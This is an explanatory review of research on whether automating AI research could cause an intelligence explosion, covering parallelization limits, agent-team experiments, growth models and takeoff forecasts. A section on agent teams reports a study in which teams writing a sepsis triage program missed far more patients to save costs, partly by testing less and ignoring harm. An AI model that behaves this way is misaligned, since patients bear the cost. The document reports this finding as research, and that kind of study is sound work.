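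*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents a more extreme version of the argument that slower employees would hold OpenAI back. It describes a hypothetical company, "SlowCorp", with a fifth of an ordinary AI company's staff and one week instead of a year to do its work, but the same total computing power. If SlowCorp would achieve far less than the ordinary company, then a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person, should achieve far more.

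A reader of the essay objected that ten times as many chips don't make a training run ten times as fast, so SlowCorp would fail whatever its researchers did. The author replies by imagining that SlowCorp's chips are also 50 times faster, so that only the amount of thinking per experiment differs. Another reader pointed out that today's methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp would do better if it had always worked under its limits, and a company that suddenly gained 200,000 researchers would also need time to adapt. The thought experiment also changes speed, numbers and skill together, so it can't show which matters most.

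### How far can research be divided?

In the N^λ formula, doubling the number of researchers helps by the same proportion however many there already are. Standard economic models of research are built on the same assumption. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this assumption is implausible.

Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, distinguishes goods from ideas. A company that doubles its workers and machines can at least make twice as many of the same products. But two research teams that write the same paper have added only one paper's worth of knowledge. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks and combine the results. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements,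 install them and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual model, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Effective research is min(R, P), where R is the research effort available and P is the amount a company can use productively at once. If a company can run 100,000 AI researchers but can coordinate only 4,000 with its current tools, the other 96,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

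Automation could make R grow very quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade continued for another decade, the number of AI copies developers could run would grow by a factor larger than the number of people on Earth. Trammell distinguishes three cases.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It explodes if the usual models say it will |
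| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technology being researched | It still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | It may grow at a higher rate, but the rate does not keep rising |

In the middle case, progress still accelerates because the amount of usable research grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Trammell gives two reasons why P is limited. One is serial depth, the chain of steps within an experiment that must wait for earlier steps. The other is coordination, since researchers have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results and fit those results together. Even a company with a huge number of chips couldn't avoid these problems by trying everything at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit weights has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store.

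Faster thinking reduces the need for coordination, because one copy running at 100 times the speed avoids the communication that 100 copies would need. It doesn't shorten experiments whose steps must run one after another. Only faster chips or better methods can do that.

AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, and it can read the whole team's code and experiment logs without years of training. It also presumably won't leave to start a competing company. Trammell thinks switching from people to AI could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together.

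The disadvantage of adding copies of a model is that they tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones by retraining each copy differently.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion. AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and his limit applies mainly to their numbers. He also has no estimate of how fast P would grow. His argument is a good reason to be less certain about forecasts that leave P out, but we can't use it to tell whether those forecasts are too early, or by how much.

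### Why a training run takes so long

Training has serial depth because it adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each of which needs the updated weights from the step before. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how the weights should change and update them. The network's layers also run one after another within a step, from first to last to process the text and then from last to first to calculate the changes.

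If a run has a million steps and each takes at least a second, the run lasts at least 11.6 days, however many chips the company has. Extra chips can process a larger batch in each step, which reduces the number of steps, but only up to a point. In a model that OpenAI researchers published in 2018, the number of steps S and the total amount of text D needed to reach a given performance are

S = S_min·(1 + B*/B) and D = D_min·(1 + B/B*),

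where B is the batch size and B* is the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches help much less. Going from B* to four times B* cuts the number of steps by 37.5% but takes 2.5 times as much computing. Even an infinitely large batch would only halve the steps.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls the resulting speed limit the "latency wall". Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the wall would block training runs beyond about 2×10³¹ operations, and that moving data between chips would become a problem at a thousandth of that size. Most experiments are far smaller, but each still has a minimum duration.

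Better methods can reduce the number of training steps. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size is near zero when training starts, rises quickly and then levels off. The paper therefore tested starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. With this method, a model with a billion weights reached a slightly better result than the original run in 43% fewer steps. Automated researchers could look for more savings of this kind, and each saving would also shorten later experiments.

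A shortage of fresh text would have the opposite effect. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), models that read the same text many times learn better from smaller batches. With a fixed deadline, training such a model on more chips can make it worse. The paper's example uses only a billion tokens, so the effect may differ in the largest runs.

### Problems that must be solved in order

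Some problems may be impossible to divide efficiently. "The Serial Scaling Hypothesis", by Liu and colleagues, argues that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more sequential steps because more parallel computing is not enough.

A problem counts as parallel here if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it in few layers. More exactly, for an input of length N, the circuit's width may grow no faster than a fixed power of N, and its depth no faster than a fixed power of log N. For an input of a million items, log₂ N is about 20, so the depth might be 20 or 400 layers instead of a million. Problems without such a circuit are inherently serial. A shallow circuit can sometimes solve them, but typically only if it is exponentially wide, which is too wide for any company to build.

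One example is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row is on or off and eight simple rules determine the next row from the current one. If inherently serial problems exist, as most theorists believe, there is no general shortcut to a distant row. A thousand processors can share the work within a row, but they still have to calculate the rows in order. A processor a thousand times as fast reaches that row a thousand times sooner. Liu and colleagues suggest that simulating many moving objects, making a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial.

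The theory applies to the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), OpenAI's run of AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took only four days, though it would have cost a customer several million dollars. Researchers can also often accept an approximate answer. For example, they can predict the result of a long training run from several short ones done at the same time. That saves time when the prediction is right, but some changes that help small models do nothing for large ones or make them worse.

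### What happens when agent teams grow

Trammell proposes measuring the limits of coordination by giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem for a fixed time. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which up to 100 copies of a small model worked for 12 hours on 12 other problems, including writing code for chips and formalising proofs. Software scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

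Adding more independent copies soon brought little extra benefit. Twenty copies achieved 60–94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Statistical theory predicts such diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of 10 attempts averages about μ + 1.5σ, the best of 100 about μ + 2.5σ and the best of 1,000 about μ + 3.2σ. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 therefore adds less than half as much as going from one to ten.

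Cooperation helped, but larger teams were not always better. When agents shared notes on a forum in groups of ten, the best of ten groups scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 independent agents. Wang and colleagues also tried larger teams on four tasks. On all four, a single team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8–30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 also did worse than the best of 100 independent agents.

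The forum spread good ideas quickly, but it also led agents to work on the same ones. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying can make a large team settle on one approach too early, which supports Trammell's concern about AI researchers who think alike.

The forum may have caused the decline in the largest teams. In teams of 64 and 100, its index listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents could easily miss older results. A better forum would be an improvement in parallelization technology and might let larger teams work well. The researchers also ran each large team size only one to five times, so it is uncertain exactly where the decline begins.

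*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller teams of agents on 30 data-science competitions. Each agent had its own graphics chip, so larger teams also had more computing power. The table shows the average percentage of contestants that the agents beat, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 3.5 percentage points.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
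|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents achieved in three hours what one achieved in 24, but doubling the team to eight made almost no difference. Eight agents that shared nothing ended up at about the level of a single agent, though they got there much sooner. In physical experiments, *ENPIRE* (2026) found that pairing more agents with more robots drastically cut the time needed to find a reliable way to control the robots.

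These studies varied the number of agents but not how fast they think. Longer runs provide some evidence about speed. On one of the tasks that Wang and colleagues studied, a single agent scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours raised the average by 5.4 points. An agent that thought twice as fast for six hours would do no more thinking than the twelve-hour agent and would have less time for experiments. It would therefore probably gain less than a point, so on this task doubling the speed would help less than adding a second agent.

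*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. As an agent's record of past attempts grows, the agent makes fewer and smaller changes. The researchers gave 30 more attempts to an agent that had stopped improving in a programming contest. It improved by 1.6% when it continued as before and by 4.5%, at about half the cost, when it kept only its best solution and started afresh. A faster agent with the same weakness would get stuck sooner. Greater speed will help more once agents can make good use of long periods of thought.

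Tan and colleagues also had agents improve the training of a small language model, a task very close to the one Trammell proposes. Four independent agents did no better than one agent with the same total budget. A team of four that shared solutions and restarted three times reduced the model's prediction error by 2%. On a similar task in *AutoScientists* (2026), specialised teams made seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent made none in 100. But the final difference was only about 0.5%, and one of the seven improvements was a recalibration of the starting result.

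The results suggest that how a team works together can matter more than its size. They come mostly from small teams and from models much weaker than the best ones, so they can't show where the limit on team size lies for an AI company. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem used 1,000 agents successfully, but the work was already divided into a list of intermediate statements. Research without such a list may be much harder to divide among so many agents.

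### When no agent takes responsibility

A larger team can also miss problems that a single agent would fix. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to find at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

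The programs written by teams caught a smaller share of cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 35–36 points with two Opus models, but only 1–5 points with two less capable models. Since the goals conflicted, the teams were saving money at the expense of patients. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore does not reliably make a safer team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams can behave less ethically than a single agent.

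Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less on the news task. In AI research, teams with the same habit could miss a fault that appears only when the parts of an experiment are combined, such as test questions that have leaked into the training data.

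Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

But sending all of a team's work through one agent can slow the team down. Wang and colleagues tried teams in which a manager assigned every task and the other agents could communicate only with the manager. On three of the tasks, these teams did worse than independent agents because the workers had to wait for the manager. An agent responsible for a whole system could cause similar delays as the team grows, since it would have more work to check. A company might therefore gain most by paying for faster versions of the few agents that others have to wait for, and running the rest as cheaper, slower copies.

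## What conditions must hold for progress to feed on itself?

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company, have enough chips for their experiments and work together well. Each improvement to the software then gives the company more or better researchers, which speeds up the next improvement. But the easier ideas get used up, so each improvement also takes more work than the last. Progress feeds on itself only if the capacity to do research grows faster than the work each new improvement takes.

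### The growth model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two effects with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two copies write in three months. The third takes 18, which four copies write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps growing.

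If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, or a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Doublings keep getting faster only if the number of papers needed rises less than twofold each time, because the number of copies doubles each time.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the same idea into an equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

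(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of A, the quality of the software, measured by how much research it can do with a given amount of computing. E is research effort and θ is a constant. λ measures how well research divides among researchers, so at λ = 1 twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to software quality, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only if r = λ/β, the returns to research, exceeds 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth keeps slowing down.

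When research divides perfectly (λ = 1), r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Infinitely many doublings |
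|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years | never |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

Crossing the threshold at r = 1 makes an infinite difference in the last column, but a much smaller one to how long a thousandfold improvement takes. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts that time from two years to about six months. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it takes a year instead of a month, a thousandfold improvement takes more than three years even at r = 2.

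If research can't be split perfectly among parallel researchers, the threshold stays at r = 1, but the speed-up above it and the slowdown below it are both weaker. With λ at 0.5, infinitely many doublings at r = 2 take a total of 6.3 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 3.4 times. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last, instead of 19%.

### How large is r?

During a long period of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubles every nine months while research effort doubles every eighteen, r is 2.

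Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test each proposed change and estimate how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be above 1.

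For four other kinds of software, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the researchers who had published on the subject. Its central estimates were all above 1, but none was significantly so. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later made estimates for language models and, again, for computer vision. The table combines these figures with estimates for the American economy as a whole. (SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true.)

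| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25–0.32 |
| Chess engines | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.3–1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |

Language models are the most relevant field, but their range is wide, from 1.1 to 3.2. The growth model requires an estimate of how much research a chip can do, which depends on how efficiently a finished model runs. But the computer vision figures measure how efficiently a model trains, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data it needs.

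Eth and Davidson first raise the estimates of r for two reasons. Better training, better use of a finished model and faster ways of running it multiply each other's effects, and new abilities also count as progress. Adjusting for each reason could double r, which leads them to a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because companies improved their software while their stock of chips was growing, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more computing power for experiments.

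These adjustments are judgment calls, and they change r by more than most of the estimates differ from 1. An explosion on fixed chips is therefore plausible, but the data don't establish that it is likely. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion and notes that acceleration is easier if hardware and software improve together.

### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy catches come first, and later catches take longer. He gives several examples. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In the chip industry, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and only a huge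 increase in people and money sustained Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years.

The growth model already includes this effect, through β. The effect's strength is what matters, and Thorstad's chip example is a case of high returns. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, so keeping up that pace required eighteen times the research effort, which is only about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson likewise cite estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips. Chip progress did not run away, because the industry had to hire people to do the research instead of having the chips do it.

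Thorstad's demand for evidence that fast growth will last is harder to answer. An intelligence explosion needs r to stay above 1 while AI improves by several orders of magnitude, but all the estimates of r come from conditions before any such explosion. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed stock of chips can only do so much, but they see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. They argue, for example, that training an AI researcher will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which leaves a lot of room for better training methods. A long period of high returns is therefore possible, but those methods may be hard to find.

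### When people still do some of the research

No company has fully automated its research, so the basic model describes a situation nobody can observe yet. It also treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

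Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing does on them. People never stop doing some of the work, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely, though only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit how much research gets done. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, a company where AI can do half the tasks could never do more than about six times as much research as its people would do alone, however much AI labour it had. At 80% of tasks the ceiling is about 62 times, and at 90% about 370 times. If only capability improves, the ceiling rises, but the company has only the same amount of AI labour to spread over more tasks.

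Each side therefore has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency version is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

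The capability version is

r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R).

Here g_h is the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete 50% of the time. The share of that growth due to better software is s, which Tadepalli puts at 46%. The parameter k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people started out doing half of the work, they would do 20% of it after one doubling and 8% after two. The result is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

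Tadepalli takes k from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. Few of these tasks are very long, and real research may include more that are, so k may be too high. At the lowest value Tadepalli considers, 0.52, r_C falls to about 1.4. It falls by about as much if research tasks cannot replace one another at all (σ = 0). With either change alone, capability still improves fast enough for progress to feed on itself, but together they lower r_C to about 0.5.

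Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

Efficiency is the likely obstacle. It had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ more than tenfold. One estimate, based on the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on a science exam, is about 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large models, is less than 10%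 a year. The return is about 1.4 with the first estimate and 0.1 with the second.

The answer also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only people, while Cunningham and colleagues also include computing power and assume that research effort triples every year. With that figure, Tadepalli's efficiency return drops from 1.07 to 0.84, below the threshold. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could stop an explosion even if both conditions held. But he treats an AI with better research taste than any person as merely more efficient, which may understate what such an AI could do.

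### What gets lost on the way round the loop

Lambert calls the process "lossy self-improvement". He expects companies to waste and duplicate more effort as they use more computing power and agents. One of his reasons is that agents can automate only a narrow kind of research. They are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's prediction error, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which requires tracking many measures at once.

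Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds such losses into a growth model. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = (potential gain × share that survives) / (loss from harder ideas).

Suppose an improvement could make later research 3% more productive but leaves the remaining ideas 2% harder to find. If the whole gain reaches the next model, R is 1.5 and the effect grows with each development cycle. If half the gain is lost because some of the AI's work fails evaluation or never reaches the next model, R is 0.75 and the effect dies out. In this example, the effect dies out whenever more than a third of the gain is lost.

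Lambert's losses therefore weaken the loop, but whether they break it depends on how much of each gain remains, which nobody has measured. For the same reason, people can stay involved without stopping the loop. A company where people quickly check and adopt good AI work may lose less than one whose agents work alone and produce results that nobody can use.

Narrow research could also produce an acceleration that soon stalls. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model whose computing cost is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the parts are equal at the start, eliminating the one AI can improve only halves the total. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its top speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think such short-lived accelerations are likely because they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. An AI might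 also keep improving on measurable research tasks without getting much better at anything else, unless it finds the general learning methods that Patel expects.

Evaluation may be the hardest part of the loop to speed up. Burtsev points out that human review and experimental capacity can run short as AI output rises, so a smaller share of the gains may survive. If a company can properly evaluate 100 changes a week and its agents propose 1,000, the other 900 have to wait or go in unchecked.

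Small improvements take especially many test questions to confirm. Suppose a model answers half of its test questions correctly and a new version does one percentage point better. If the two versions answer separate sets of questions, each must answer about 20,000 before the difference stands out clearly from chance. A half-point improvement requires four times as many. This matters because much of the progress in AI has come from many small gains.

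The usual reply is that AI can do the evaluating too. This is easy for prediction error, which takes little compute to measure on a large body of text and isn't very noisy. But prediction error is also the kind of narrow measure that Lambert warns about. Broader abilities need well-designed tests, and METR recently rated the best models as borderline at designing them. If AI learns to do this well, more of each gain will survive and the loop will get stronger. Otherwise, a company could have thousands of productive researchers and no reliable way to tell which of their ideas to keep.

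### How delay limits the acceleration

In the example with the research papers, every discovery immediately gives the company more researchers. In practice, the company must first train and test a new model and put it to work. Burtsev shows that this delay doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1, but it limits how fast the effects can build up. However quickly the company does research, the extra progress from an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle. With R at 1.5, it can grow 2.25-fold a year if a cycle takes six months, and about fivefold if a cycle takes three months.

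When R first rises above 1, the acceleration is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. Fast progress isn't good evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because in Burtsev's model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds everything up without changing R. So we can't tell from the recent acceleration at Anthropic whether the company's R is above 1, even if AI caused most of that acceleration.

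The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's, through published papers, shared tools or people who change jobs. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. An outside evaluator who examined only one company could miss this.

Delay also rules out most routes to a singularity in the strict sense. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if trips round the loop shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited period. Trips that halve in length each time, as in Yudkowsky's chip example, shrink fast enough. If the nth trip instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the trips still shrink towards zero, but their total length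 grows without limit.

Growth can still be faster than exponential when every development cycle takes the same time. If each generation adds the square of its current level, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806. Its level would soon be far above any exponential curve but would always remain finite. Ord considers this kind of growth the default for an AI that improves faster than exponentially, because nobody can make a development cycle arbitrarily short.

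Companies could still shorten the cycle a great deal. Eth and Davidson imagine that better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of ten to train a larger model and the remaining factor of three to finish sooner, which would cut a two-month run to about 20 days. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. That is consistent with Ord's argument, since several months of acceleration don't require infinitely many cycles. The acceleration depends on companies giving up some capability each time to get the next model sooner.

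### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three responses: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI's capabilities, and how much better capabilities add to research effort. If the product exceeds 1, AI can sustain the acceleration without more people or chips.

One estimate puts the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points of capability on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. For the product of the return to research, this gain in points, and the increase in research effort per point to reach 1, each extra point must increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

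Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. With Kwa's more cautious estimate of 2.5 times, each point would have added about 6%. To reach the threshold over the same period, AI would have had to make staff around ten times as productive.

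Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold and calculates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, which offers another way to estimate the uncertain third response. The model multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by the value of each extra point of capability, which is worth roughly as much as having 15–30% more copies. If a tenth of spending is used to run AI researchers, each point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. The loop would then be 5 to 10 times too weak, the same gap that Naam calculates.

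But nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and it is probably rising fast, given how quickly OpenAI has increased the computing power it uses for coding agents. By this method, the loop would reach the threshold when between half and all of research spending went to running AI researchers. The value of an extra point also comes from a 2023 study, done before agents could do much research. Naam's figure may therefore describe the recent past well but be a poor guide to next year.

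Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR has since found one in its assessment of Anthropic. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions.

In a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill identify the effect of better models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the loop. They find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judge that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and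 researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, expects the gap to keep narrowing, mainly by extrapolating from how quickly companies are automating their research.

All these calculations hold the stock of chips fixed, but better AI also brings in revenue that companies can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these effects add to the software loop, so progress could keep accelerating even if software alone could not sustain it. This wider loop is slower because it depends on customers, investors and the construction of factories and data centres.

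### What companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues see three gaps in the data as most important: how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes directly, for example the share of technical advances it produces. Data on the first would also settle much of the disagreement over Tadepalli's efficiency estimate, especially if companies reported separately how much cheaper their models are to run.

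A company's spending indicates what helps its research most, because a company that uses its money well spends more on those things. If it spends 20% of its research budget on running AI researchers, then having 10% more of them should increase its research effort by about 2%. This estimate is approximate because companies don't always buy the ideal mix. But they already have the figures in their accounts, and publishing them would reveal few technical secrets.

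Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure the most uncertain link, which is how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model. If the two models were only one point apart, a 15% difference in productivity could easily be lost among the differences between teams. If they were ten points apart, the better model would make teams about four times as productive if each point raised productivity by 15%, and about 2.4 times as productive if each point raised it by 9%.

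## How quickly do researchers and forecasters expect it to happen?

To predict when the loop would produce a given kind of AI, forecasters estimate how much research separates it from the previous kind and how fast automated researchers would do that research. Dividing the amount of research by the speed gives the calendar time between the two. Forecasters would need both estimates even if they knew that the loop could sustain itself.

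### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) makes this calculation for the AI 2027 scenario. It assumes that a company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence without more computing power for training. The table gives the central estimates. The third column shows how long people would need to reach the next milestone without help from AI.

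| Milestone | Speedup of software progress | Human research to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the whole job as well as the best human researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
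| Superintelligence: far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The definition of a superhuman coder requires that the company be able to run 30 agents for every human researcher using 5% of its computing power, and that each agent finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that the agents need not write or think 30 times as fast, since they could also save time by making fewer mistakes.

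They guess that coding as a whole would become about 100 times faster, but research only five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Part of the fivefold gain would come from using chips differently. Today a company may run one team's experiments while another team writes code, but if coding took almost no time, the company could keep its chips on the most promising project.

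The central estimates add up to 118 years of human research, which would take almost 24 years at a constant fivefold speedup. If the speedup instead rises by a steady percentage as the work between two milestones gets done, the first gap takes about five months, the second less than four and the third about two. The total of about ten months is close to the one-year median from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

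The first gap requires the least research but takes the most time, so the forecast is more sensitive to the early speedups than to the more speculative later ones. Doubling the last gap to 190 years would add two months to the forecast, while halving the superhuman coder's speedup would add almost three months.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human research, and the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

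### How AI 2027 has held up

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. The scenario is therefore not a prediction that superintelligence will probably arrive in 2027, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75%, and in August they revised it to 70–90%.

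These averages are weak evidence about the loop itself. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one participant objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters estimated that AI's boost to research was then only 17% of what they had predicted.

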